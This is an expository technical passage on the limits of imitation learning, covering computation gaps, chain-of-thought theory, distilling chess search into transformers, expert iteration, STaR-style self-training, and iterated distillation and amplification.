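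A simple estimate of epiplexity, the area between the training loss curve and its final level, depends on how well the experimenters tuned the network. The high entropy measured for rule 30 means only that these transformers found no pattern, and a different kind of program might find one. As the budget $T$ grows, time-bounded entropy usually falls and epiplexity usually rises, because a stronger learner finds structure in some of what looked like noise.

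The order of the data also matters, as it did when a text gave a product before its prime factors. Finzi and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the result of eight steps of rule 30 from the starting row, and it reached the lowest loss that Shannon's theory allows. When the transformer was trained to recover the starting row from the result, its loss stayed above that minimum. In records of chess games, putting the final board before the moves raised both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity, so the task was harder and the model had more to learn from it. At small compute budgets the two orders gave the same results, probably because the model had learned only surface statistics.

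### A multiplication the learner cannot finish

Suppose a learner must answer 4,738 × 6,291 in one pass, but can only estimate the size of the product and work out its last digit. The correct answer is 29,806,758. Rounding the factors to 4,700 and 6,300 gives 29.6 million, so the answer starts with "29". The factors end in 8 and 1, so the answer ends in 8. The learner can't work out the five digits in between.

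The mixture optimum now returns in a new form. If the learner's answer can depend on the input only through certain features $\phi(X)$ that it manages to compute, then $\phi(X)$ takes the place of the learner's view $Z$ in the earlier derivation. The best policy is the average of the correct answers over all inputs that share those features. If the middle digits look uniform across such inputs, the learner should give each digit a probability of 10%, and its uncertainty is

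$$5 \ln 10 = 11.5 \text{ nats}$$

although the Shannon entropy of the answer, given the factors, is zero. When the learner samples, it writes something like 29,413,568. This is a definite number of the right size with the right last digit, and it has one chance in 100,000 of being correct. The uncertainty is in the probabilities, and a reader who sees only the number cannot tell that five of its digits were guesses.

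A little more computation removes some of the uncertainty, just as a hint would. Multiplying the last two digits of each factor gives 38 × 91 = 3,458, so the product ends in 58. Its other four digits are still unknown, which leaves 9.2 nats of uncertainty. The digits of 6,291 add up to 18, so it is a multiple of 9, and the product must be too. This cuts the remaining candidates about ninefold and lowers the uncertainty to 7.0 nats, and enough further steps bring it to zero.

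In the fork example, the designer of the task decided what the learner could see. Here, training selects the learner's features, and two networks of the same size might learn different ones. The average also applies only if the learner can spread its probability freely over the answers it cannot tell apart, but some learners cannot produce the demonstrator's best behavior at all.

### When the learner can copy only the failures

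Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives an example in *Against mimicry*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. A person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials the person stacks them in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses. The robot can stack blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also knock the pile over in almost exactly the way the person does.

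Treat a fast success, a slow success and a failure as three different actions. The person's probabilities are 95%, 0% and 5%. The robot can never produce the first, so it has to divide its probability between the other two. Under reverse divergence, which penalizes whatever the demonstrator would not do, any chance of a slow success costs infinitely much. Always failing costs

$$1 \times \ln \frac{1}{0.05} = \ln 20 = 3.0 \text{ nats}$$

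so the best imitation is a robot that fails every time. The result does not depend on the zero. If the person stacked slowly once in a million trials, the best robot would still fail 99.998% of the time.

Switching to forward divergence does not help. It is infinite for every policy available to the robot, because the person succeeds quickly in 95% of trials and the robot never does. If the robot had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fast success, the divergence would be finite, but it would be lowest when the robot failed the other 99.9% of the time, because the record contains no slow successes. Arbital lists two more criteria with the same outcome: making the robot and the person do the same thing as often as possible, and making them as hard as possible to tell apart.

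How well the robot can imitate the person depends largely on what counts as the same action. If the record showed only whether the blocks were standing at the end, a slow success would match a fast one, and the robot could copy the person perfectly by succeeding 95% of the time. The demonstrations don't show whether speed matters, so whoever designs the training has to decide that it doesn't. Christiano suggests falling back on maximizing either a goal inferred from the person's behavior or a rater's score for how well each action reproduces what the person meant to do.

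The robot lacks speed rather than computation, but the same arithmetic applies whenever a learner can't reproduce a demonstrator's successes and can easily reproduce its mistakes. The robot is an extreme case, because a language model can usually give a right answer some probability. The more practical question is therefore how much harm an imperfect fit does.

### Errors that grow with length

Rohatgi and colleagues study this for demonstrators that produce sequences of $H$ steps, such as the tokens of a long answer. They compare two distributions over whole sequences, $P$ and $Q$, by the squared Hellinger distance:

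$$D^2(P, Q) = \sum_y \big(\sqrt{P(y)} - \sqrt{Q(y)}\big)^2$$

$D$ is 0 when the distributions agree and 2 when they have no sequence in common. If each sequence gets a score from 0 to 1, the learner's average score is at most $D$ below the demonstrator's.

When the learner's class of policies $\Pi$ contains the demonstrator's policy, log-loss training on $n$ recorded sequences satisfies, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

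$$D^2 \le \frac{2 \ln(|\Pi| / \delta)}{n}$$

The bound does not depend on the sequence length $H$. With $2^{1000}$ policies, a million examples and $\delta = 1\%$, the bound is 0.0014, so the score drops by at most 0.04 whether the sequences have ten tokens or ten thousand. Small errors in copying therefore need not accumulate as a text gets longer, contrary to common belief.

When the class does not contain the demonstrator's policy, the learner's error can grow with the sequence length $H$. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which the best available policy has a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$ or less from the demonstrator's, while log-loss training produces one whose squared distance grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^2 H$ until it reaches a constant. Log loss adds up penalties token by token, so it can be lower for a policy that is slightly wrong everywhere than for one that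 is very wrong on rare occasions.

Suppose every sequence has 1,000 tokens. Candidate A matches the demonstrator perfectly on 99.9% of sequences. On the rest, it gives each token a probability $e \approx 2.7$ times too low, which adds one nat of loss per token. Its average excess loss is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 nat per sequence. Candidate B gives 52% to tokens that should have 50%, which adds 0.0008 nats per token, or 0.8 nats per sequence. Training therefore selects B, even though A's squared distance from the demonstrator is at most 0.002 and B's is 0.36.

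Better algorithms can remove part of the problem. If the learner can see the teacher's probabilities, mixing them into the loss prevents a few very improbable tokens from dominating it. The $\rho$-estimator, which compares policies on whole sequences, keeps the error within a constant factor of the best available at any length. It requires solving a difficult minimax problem, so it has little practical use, but it shows what the data would permit. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, any method that fits each step in turn does worse on some tasks than the best available policy by a factor of $\Omega(H)$, which grows at least in proportion to the number of steps $H$. But in their construction, the best policy's squared distance is only $2^{-H}$. At 20 steps, that is about one millionth, which is still negligible when multiplied by 20. They leave open whether a more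 damaging example exists.

The theory is most informative about learners that can nearly match the demonstrator. The multiplication learner is far from that. It gives the right answer a probability of one in 100,000, so its squared distance is 1.99 out of a possible 2, and amplification could barely increase it. For such a learner, the urgent question is which computations a network of fixed size can carry out at all.

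### What fixed depth rules out

Theorists usually study what transformers can compute by comparing them with circuits. A threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of such gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input's length. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and no written steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, so it fails on problems outside the class once the input is long enough. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys these results.

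Several ordinary tasks seem to be beyond what a fixed-depth transformer can do in one pass. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) considers evaluating an arithmetic expression and solving a system of linear equations, both with numbers that wrap around at a prime. For any depth, there is a problem size that no transformer of that depth can solve in one pass, even if its width grows polynomially with the problem. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) considers the problem of deciding whether a route leads from one point to another on a map of one-way links. Checking a single link is trivial, and a simple outer program can answer the whole question by checking links one after another and keeping a list of the points it has reached. A fixed-depth model that has to answer directly cannot get the answer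 right for every map.

These results depend on widely believed but unproved conjectures that some seemingly harder class of problems is not contained in TC⁰. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that researchers have no strong lower bounds even for threshold circuits with three layers. Even if the conjectures hold, ordinary multiplication is not one of the hard tasks, because threshold circuits of constant depth can do it. The theory therefore does not rule out a large transformer computing 4,738 × 6,291 in one pass. A learner that guesses the middle digits may be too small, or training may never have found the right weights.

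### What written steps add

Writing out intermediate results lets the learner run the same layers again on those results. The multiplication becomes easy when the learner can write the partial products 4,738, 426,420, 947,600 and 28,428,000 and then add them up.

In theory, a very short text adds nothing to what the model can compute. Gai and colleagues argue that if the number of tokens grows only as the logarithm of the input length, the model could write only polynomially many texts, and a circuit can check all of them in parallel using two extra layers. Such a model is still confined to TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal show that transformers can recognize every regular language if the number of steps is proportional to the input length. Regular languages are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check in one reading, such as whether a text contains an even number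 of commas.

Le and colleagues build on the result that if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves a problem in $t$ steps, a transformer can solve it with a number of written steps proportional to $t$, provided $t$ is at least the input length. A learner could therefore match almost any demonstrator that works from the same input, if it were allowed to write for as long as the demonstrator computed. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) ran a small test of the general idea on four arithmetic problems. Three of them required steps to be done in order, and transformers could express the solutions to those three only by writing out steps.

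### Being able to represent an answer and being able to learn it

Training may never find weights that let a network solve a problem, even when a proof shows that such weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal give this warning about their own results.

Parity is the standard example. The input is a string of, say, 100 bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones among 50 particular positions is odd. The learner has to find which positions count. There are about $10^{29}$ possible choices, but little more than a hundred labeled examples are normally enough to identify the right one, because each example is a linear equation and a computer can solve the system by elimination. Gradient descent has great trouble finding it. Even with 49 of the 50 relevant bits, the chance of guessing the answer is still 50%, so a partly correct solution doesn't reduce the loss and training has no gradient to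 follow.

Written steps give gradient training a signal to follow. If the training text gives the running parity after each relevant bit, every step combines just two values. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that gradient training needs many iterations when it sees only the answers, but a single update when it sees correct intermediate steps. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) supports a similar conclusion with an upper limit on the error for parity. The limit grows exponentially with the length of the string when the model answers in one pass, and linearly when it writes the steps. This is weaker evidence that one-pass learning has to fail, because an upper limit can be loose and this one assumes that training finds a solution at least as simple and stable as one built by hand in the paper.

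The steps also have to be consistent. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) trained transformers on parities of up to 90 relevant bits out of 100. When every example used the same order of steps, the amount of data needed for 95% accuracy hardly depended on the number of relevant bits. When each example followed its own random order, the amount grew almost in proportion to that number. A corpus written by many people, who solve the same kind of problem in different ways, probably resembles the second case.

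Seeing the steps in training and being allowed to write them when answering are separate advantages. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) summarizes results for a learner that can always run all $T$ steps when it answers. The data this learner needs grows only with the logarithm of $T$ if its training examples include the steps, but can grow in proportion to $T$ if they contain only final answers. Hiding the steps can therefore greatly increase the data needed even when the learner has enough computation. Conversely, a learner trained with written steps may eventually not need to write them. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that transformers can learn to solve parity internally after such training.

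### Which gaps more capacity can close

Gai and colleagues tested whether extra capacity helps by distilling search procedures into single models. In one experiment, a small transformer completed sequences of nested brackets while an outer program checked its progress and made it backtrack. Students of the same size, trained on complete records of this process, performed worse than the teacher no matter how the experimenters varied the amount of data, the mix of examples and the length of training. Larger students caught up. Students of the original size also caught up when the backtracking rule was simpler, at least on the kind of problem they had trained on.

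Writing out more steps also worked. On arithmetic expressions that took 20 steps to evaluate, a model trained to write only the first few steps did much worse alone than with a search procedure that checked its moves. A model that wrote 19 or 20 steps did as well alone as with the search.

The same pattern appeared in competition mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B solved about 31% of the test problems alone and 43.6% when an outer program combined the results of 85 calls to it. A student with the same 1.7 billion parameters, trained to write out this teacher's whole process in one go, leveled off near 36%. Training more of its weights added only 2.2 points, whereas a student with 4 billion parameters scored higher than the teacher. Gai and colleagues attribute the gap to what the smaller students can represent. That fits the data, but larger networks are also easier to train and start with more knowledge,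 and the experiments do not separate these explanations.

None of this narrows an information gap. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) considers a student that must decide which measurement to take next, imitating a teacher that already knows the results and the correct label. The share of the teacher's choices that the student can match has a ceiling, which depends only on how often the teacher makes different choices when the student has the same observations. Architecture and optimization do not affect it. According to *RAIL* (2026), the gap disappears if the teacher's extra observations add no information about the teacher's action beyond what the student's observation provides. A pure computation gap always meets that condition, because the teacher has no extra observations.

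Memorization can make up for missing computation but not for missing information. There are about 40.5 million pairs of four-digit numbers, ignoring order, and a large enough model could store the product of every pair and answer each question correctly in one pass, though it might still be unable to multiply five-digit numbers. Storing answers doesn't help at the fork with a hidden reward, because the same view is paired with "left" half the time and "right" the other half.

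Some computation gaps still can't be closed in practice. A good pseudorandom generator's earlier bits determine its later ones, but if finding the seed means trying up to $2^{256}$ possibilities, no learner will ever be large enough or write for long enough to predict them.

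## Copying game-tree search into a fast network

Chess and Go let researchers measure how much of a slow search a fast network can absorb. The search and the network look at the same board, so nearly all of the gap is in computation, and matches between them put a number on it. The usual measure is the Elo rating. If one player's rating is $d$ points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

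$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A player with a 200-point Elo lead is expected to score 76% against their opponent, and a player with a 400-point lead 91%. Each pool of players has its own zero point, so it is only safe to compare ratings from the same pool.

### Copying Stockfish once

Ruoss and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They used Stockfish to label about 530 million positions and trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters on three targets. In the action-value version, which has 15.3 billion labels, the network takes a board and a legal move and predicts Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after that move. In the state-value version, it takes only the board and predicts Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning from that position. In the behavioral-cloning version, it predicts Stockfish's best move.

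The cloned network needs one forward pass to choose a move. A value network needs one pass for each legal move, about 30 in all, and a small program then picks the move with the best score. This looks one move ahead, but no pass uses another's output, so the limit on consecutive steps does not change.

The main models predict action values. In a tournament with 400 games per pairing, they came out as follows.

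| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the demonstrator) | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per board | 2935 | 100.0% |

The largest network is 412 points behind its demonstrator, so it should score about 9% in a match between them. The demonstrator was a handicapped version of Stockfish that had to spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move, including the hopeless ones. Stockfish was 224 points stronger when it could divide the same total time as it liked.

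Memorization can't explain how well the networks did. Almost every game soon reaches a position that isn't in the training data, which contained only 1.33% of the puzzle boards. A puzzle also counted as solved only if the network found every move of the solution.

On the website Lichess, the largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. (The tournament scale is anchored to the second figure, so the network's tournament rating matches it by construction.) Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap. Programs play on in lost positions where humans resign; humans and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable; and the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs punish more reliably than people do. The third explanation is what one would expect of a player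 that cannot calculate, but the evidence for it is one chess master's informal review of the games.

### What holds the copy back

If the network is limited by how many steps it can compute in sequence, extra layers should help. Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth of a small model while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, dropped unexpectedly to 40.5% with four, then rose to 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with sixteen, before returning to 79.5% with 32. Depth clearly helps up to a point, but the plateau is harder to interpret because a deeper network with the same number of parameters has narrower layers, and very deep networks are also harder to train.

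They also varied how long Stockfish spent computing each label. Puzzle accuracy was 84.0% with 0.05 seconds per label, 85.4% with 0.1, 84.3% with 0.2 and 83.3% with 0.5. Using ten times as much computation for the labels made no consistent difference to this small model's accuracy, which suggests that the limiting factor was the learner rather than the quality of the labels.

The choice of target mattered much more. When Ruoss and colleagues trained small models on the same million games, the action-value model solved 83.3% of the puzzles, the state-value model 77.5% and the cloned model 65.7%. Much of the gap comes from the amount of data. A million games yield about 1.6 billion action values but only about 55 million positions, each with one state value and one best move. They therefore repeated the comparison with 40 million labels of each kind.

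| Target | Elo relative to cloning, same games | Elo relative to cloning, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Action value | +492 | +252 |
| State value | +257 | +264 |
| Best move (cloning) | 0 | 0 |

So data volume explains all of the action-value model's lead over the state-value model, and about half of its lead over cloning. Ruoss and colleagues think the rest of the lead over cloning comes from information that a best-move label leaves out. If one move wins 61% of the time and another wins 60%, only the first is labeled best, and the second counts the same as a move that gives away the queen. If two moves tie, the choice of label is arbitrary. They suspect that training on the engine's preferences over all the moves would largely close the gap. The value models also use about 30 times as much computation per move when they play, which must help.

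The cloned model performed poorly and learned less than the state-value model, even though each of its labels took about thirty times as much search. Finding the best move required a search of every legal move, whereas estimating a state value required a single 50-millisecond search.

### Won games it fails to win

The networks could fail to win from completely winning positions. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it outputs the number of moves to mate instead of a score, and Ruoss and colleagues recorded all such cases as a 100% chance of winning. A mate in three and a mate in five therefore got the same label. They also sorted the percentages into 128 bins, which put other nearly certain wins in the top bin too. The network's only input is the current board, and it keeps no plan from one move to the next, so it can switch repeatedly between winning lines until the game is drawn or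 it makes a real mistake.

More computation would not fix this, since even a perfect copy of the labels would score the two mates equally. The labels left out the distance to mate, which was available to the engine. In play, Ruoss and colleagues got around the problem by letting Stockfish choose the move whenever the network's top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish also evaluated the position as won. They also made the program check whether a move would repeat the position for the third time, which is a draw, because a single board does not show the history of the game. The missing history is a small information gap in an experiment that is otherwise about computation.

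### Searchless chess since then

Later networks improved mostly through designs that suit the chessboard. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) gave the network one token per square and a better way of representing how squares relate to each other, since two opposite corners are far apart but lie on the same diagonal. The network was trained on games that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, had played against itself with search. Choosing moves in a single pass, it matched the puzzle score of the 270-million-parameter model and rated 48 points higher, with about one thirtieth of the computation per move. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which has 191 million parameters. It rates 2374 with one pass per move and 2466 with one pass per legal move, on a scale that again puts the 270-million-parameter model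 at 2299. *DiffuSearch*, described in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), instead builds the look-ahead into a diffusion model, a network that produces its answer over several rounds of refinement.

The strength of searchless chess networks in human terms is less certain than the word "grandmaster" suggests. *CHSM8* (2026) re-rated the three transformers from the original experiment against Stockfish and got 2403, 2584 and 2505 from smallest to largest, so the middle model rated higher than the largest. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer the term "master strength" and point out that the only results against people are online blitz and one exhibition match. Leela's network won all five games of that match against a player rated above 2100, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). Nobody has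 tested these networks at slow time controls. Engines with search are much stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on yet another scale.

Miłosz and colleagues also show where the best searchless network fails. They gave it positions with a forced mate and counted a position as solved only if every move it played kept the mate.

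| Forced mate in | Solved in single passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

Little of the decline comes from longer mates requiring more correct moves. If each of five moves were as easy as a mate in one, the network would still solve 99.7% of mates in five. The decline is consistent with longer mates requiring more look-ahead than the network's layers can compute, although they may differ from short ones in other ways.

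They then tried to improve the network with 2,000 training steps of self-play without search. They had reason to expect a gain because the network had learned to predict how much a search explores each move, which is only a rough guide to the best move for a player that cannot search, and because it had learned from positions that stronger, searching players reach. The best version gained about 17 Elo points, with an uncertainty of 8, and accuracy on mates in four rose from 77% to 81%. Nearly all the improvement came in positions where the original network had almost chosen the right move. The right move was already its second choice in 71% of the positions it got wrong, and training never recovered a right move that had a probability below 5%. The Elo gain may be an overestimate, since it is the highest of many configurations.

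As a control, Miłosz and colleagues trained the same network directly on puzzle solutions. Its score on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating in actual games fell by 258 Elo points. The difference between 95.4% and 99.8% in the first table is therefore weaker evidence of the copy's quality than the 412-point Elo difference.

### Expert iteration

A network that copies Stockfish can at best become as good as Stockfish, and someone has to build Stockfish first. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, removed both limits with expert iteration, an algorithm that builds the demonstrator from the learner itself.

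1. Start with any policy, even a random one.
2. Build a demonstrator by putting this policy inside a tree search, where it suggests which moves to examine.
3. Let the policy play against itself and collect positions from the games.
4. Run the demonstrator on each position and record its verdict as a training target.
5. Train a new policy to predict these targets in a single pass.
6. Put the new policy inside the search to get a new demonstrator, and return to step 3.

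The search is usually Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations through many simulated lines of play. Each simulation walks down the tree of moves examined so far until it reaches a new position, estimates who is winning there and passes the estimate back up. In AlphaZero and its relatives, the simulation picks at every step the move $a$ with the largest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,\pi_\theta(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

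Here $Q(a)$ is the average estimate so far for lines that begin with $a$, $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the network's probability for $a$, $n(a)$ is the number of visits to $a$, $N$ is the total number of visits and $c$ is a constant. The second term directs early visits to moves to which the network gives high probability. It shrinks as visits accumulate, so the results of the search gradually outweigh the network's probabilities.

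After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits. Training could use that move alone, but Anthony and colleagues used the visit counts instead, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_a \frac{n(a)}{N} \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

If 10,000 simulations gave 5,200 visits to one move and 4,600 to another, a network trained on visit counts learns that the moves are nearly equal, whereas the best-move label would hide this. Anthony and colleagues compared the two targets on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Networks trained on either target failed to predict the search's move about 47% of the time. Yet the network trained on visit counts was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger, because its errors did less harm. The same loss of detail had affected the cloned chess network.

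After three further rounds of data from positions reached by its own play, this first network won 87 of 162 games against the plain search it had copied, which used 10,000 simulations per move. A one-pass network can thus match a search that is weak enough. When Anthony and colleagues put the network inside the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the plain version. Doubling the number of simulations instead gave a win rate of only 56%. After many more rounds, the full system won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program with hand-built theorem proving, when each used 10,000 simulations.

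DeepMind developed the same idea independently for Go. In AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe, a single network gives both move probabilities $p$ and an estimate $v$ of who will win. It plays against itself with 1,600 simulations per move and then trains on

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

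where $\pi$ holds the search's visit proportions, $z$ is the actual winner (+1 or −1) and the last term keeps the weights small. The middle term is ordinary imitation of the search. The first has no counterpart in the Stockfish experiment, because it ties the network to the real result of the game and not to anyone's opinion of the position.

Starting from random play, this loop took three days to produce a program that won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture on human expert games. That network predicted human moves better, but within 24 hours of training the self-taught program was playing better than it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to other games,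 and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation of the result.

### Why the demonstrator stays one step ahead

In expert iteration, the demonstrator is the current network plus a fixed amount of search. It is better than the network but not vastly better, because the search uses the network to choose which lines to explore and to evaluate the positions at the end of them. Anthony and colleagues describe progress in terms of two gaps. The gap between the current network and the search built on it limits how much the next network can gain, and the gap between the next network and that same search shows how much of that gain training failed to capture. Once the network matches the search, a new search built on it is better again.

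*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) makes this precise. The visit proportions turn out to approximate the solution of

$$\bar\pi = \arg\max_{y}\Big[\sum_a Q(a)\,y(a) - \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, y)\Big], \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of legal moves. The first part rewards a policy $y$ for choosing moves that look good in the search, and the second penalizes it for departing from the network. The penalty weight $\lambda_N$ falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a longer search may move further away. The solution has a simple form,

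$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\,\pi_\theta(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

with $\alpha$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. If the $Q$ values hold still, the visit proportions differ from this solution by at most $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$.

Suppose there are two legal moves. The network gives the first a probability of 90%, but the search finds that it wins half the time and that the second wins 60% of the time. With $c = 1$, the share of the better move in the training target depends on the number of simulations:

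| Simulations | Probability of the better move |
|---|---|
| 0 (the network alone) | 10% |
| 25 | 18% |
| 100 | 32% |
| 1,600 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

A search of 100 simulations still favors the worse move, but it moves the network in the right direction. If the network learns this target exactly and the loop repeats, the better move rises from 32% to 57%, 76% and 87% over the next three rounds. The four rounds use 400 simulations in total, while a single search of 400 would reach only 59%. Real networks learn their targets imperfectly and $Q$ values change during a search, so these figures only illustrate why several small searches, each followed by training, can work better than one large search.

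The formula can also cause the search to miss good moves. A move with a tiny prior probability gets a tiny bonus, so with a small simulation budget the search may never visit it, and its share of the target then does not rise however good the move is. AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the network's suggestions at the start of each search so that it sometimes visits moves it would otherwise neglect. Anthony and colleagues instead used a rule that tries every move at least once.

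### Why search still helps at the end

In practice, search still improves play after many rounds of training the network to imitate it. Ruoss and colleagues entered AlphaZero and Leela in their tournament in three forms: the policy alone, the value estimate applied to every legal move, and the full engine with 400 simulations.

| Engine | Policy, one pass | Values, one pass per legal move | Search, 400 simulations |
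|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search raised AlphaZero's rating by 693 points and Leela's by 566. The gain was larger in Go, where Silver and colleagues report a rating of 3,055 for AlphaGo Zero's network alone and 5,185 for the same network with five seconds of search per move.

One reason follows from the formula for $\bar\pi$. Search leaves a policy unchanged only if all the moves the policy still plays have the same value. The network would therefore have to put all its probability on the best moves in every position it might meet. But a network of fixed size treats some different positions alike and gives them similar move probabilities, which are a compromise between them. Search runs on one position at a time, so it can correct the network where that compromise is wrong.

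Another reason the network stays weaker than the search is that any improvement in the network also improves the search that uses it. The network does keep learning from earlier searches. Anthony and colleagues found that later networks comfortably outplayed earlier demonstrators. AlphaGo Zero's network, playing without search, reached an Elo rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the original AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion with a search run on 176 graphics processors. By then, AlphaGo Zero's search had improved too.

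These policies also learned to guide a search rather than to play alone. That seems to matter little, since Miłosz and colleagues gained only about 17 points by retraining for solo play, though a longer run might gain more.

Search can also take a lot of computation for the strength it adds. According to *CHSM8*, a small chess model called ChessLFM gained about 310 rating points from its own search but took 30 times as long per move. Two other networks that used a single pass per move scored 58% and 60% against the searching version in direct matches, although they rated about 100 points below it in games against Stockfish.

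### The same loop in language models

A language model can go through the same cycle without a game tree. The extra computation then consists of repeated attempts, and a check on the final answer replaces the game's result. STaR, from Zelikman and colleagues, was the first widely known version. The model reads a few worked examples, then writes out reasoning and an answer for each question in a large set. The program keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers, adds reasoning that the model produced when given the answer as a hint, trains the model on all of it and repeats. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) treats this procedure, without the hints, as ordinary imitation of a filtered dataset, in which the model learns to predict both the reasoning and the answer.

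A later variant, rejection sampling, makes many attempts at each question and keeps only the correct ones. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$. A correct attempt then takes $1/p$ tries on average, and the kept attempts follow the model's own distribution restricted to correct answers. Every kept attempt is $1/p$ times as likely under this filtered distribution as under the model, so

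$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{filtered} \,\|\, \text{model}) = \ln \frac{1}{p}$$

For $p = 50\%$ this is 0.7 nats, and for $p = 5\%$ it is 3.0. No other distribution that always answers correctly is closer to the model by this measure. So here too the demonstrator is only modestly ahead, and the gap grows as questions get harder. With 32 attempts, a model that succeeds 5% of the time has an 81% chance of producing at least one example to learn from. If it never succeeds, it learns nothing from that question, just as the chess network never recovered the moves it had nearly ruled out. STaR uses hints to get around this.

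Unlike a chess network, the new model can write out its reasoning, so it has as many tokens to work with as the successful attempts used, but it can't make 19 failed attempts first.

Checking only the answer lets bad reasoning through. Zelikman and colleagues found that the first model has to be better than chance, and that GPT-2 was too weak to get started even on arithmetic. They also warn about questions with few possible answers, where guesses are often right. If a model reasons correctly on 20% of yes-or-no questions and guesses on the rest, it gets 60% right, and two thirds of the reasoning that passes the check comes from lucky guesses.

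Theorem proving largely avoids this, because a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. According to *TaoBench* (2026), the DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2 families improve by training on their own successful proofs and on the subgoals they split harder proofs into. *Compile to Compress* (2026) applies expert iteration to repairs. The prover revises its last failed attempt until the compiler accepts the proof or the budget runs out, then trains on the successful sequences of revisions. The developers repeat this process because a prover that has learned to fix its old mistakes starts to make new ones and needs new training data to fix them.

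*ProofOptimizer* (2025) describes a training loop for shortening proofs. The model proposes four simplifications of each of 145,000 proofs. It then trains on the shortest one that the Lean compiler accepts, if that version is at least 20% shorter than the original. The next round starts from the shortened proofs. The developers also pair the original proofs with the versions produced after several rounds, so the model learns to do in one step what it first did in several.

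In *OptProver* (2026), a prover for optimization problems improved sharply in the first round and by less in each later round. The developers attributed the slowdown to the remaining problems, which needed longer proofs with less room for error. The formula for $p$ predicts this pattern, since problems with a high success rate supply most of the early training data and hard ones supply almost none.

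### Iterated distillation and amplification

All these loops need an external check on whether an answer is right, such as the rules of Go, an answer key or a compiler. Many important questions have no such check. For example, no program can decide whether a proposed policy is wise. For these questions, Paul Christiano proposed iterated distillation and amplification, a loop in which a person takes the place of the search algorithm.

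The loop begins with a model $M_0$ that imitates a person's answers to questions they can deal with quickly. In the amplification step, the person takes on a harder question with many copies of $M_0$ as assistants. They break the question into parts, pass the parts to the copies, read the replies, ask follow-up questions and put together an answer. The team is slow but more capable than either the person or the model alone. In the distillation step, training produces a new model $M_1$ that gives the team's answers directly. The person then works with copies of $M_1$, and so on:

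$$M_{n+1} = \text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}(\text{person}, M_n)\big)$$

Amplification and distillation closely parallel AlphaGo Zero's training, a comparison Christiano made himself. Amplification corresponds to tree search, with subquestions in place of moves, and distillation to training on visit counts.

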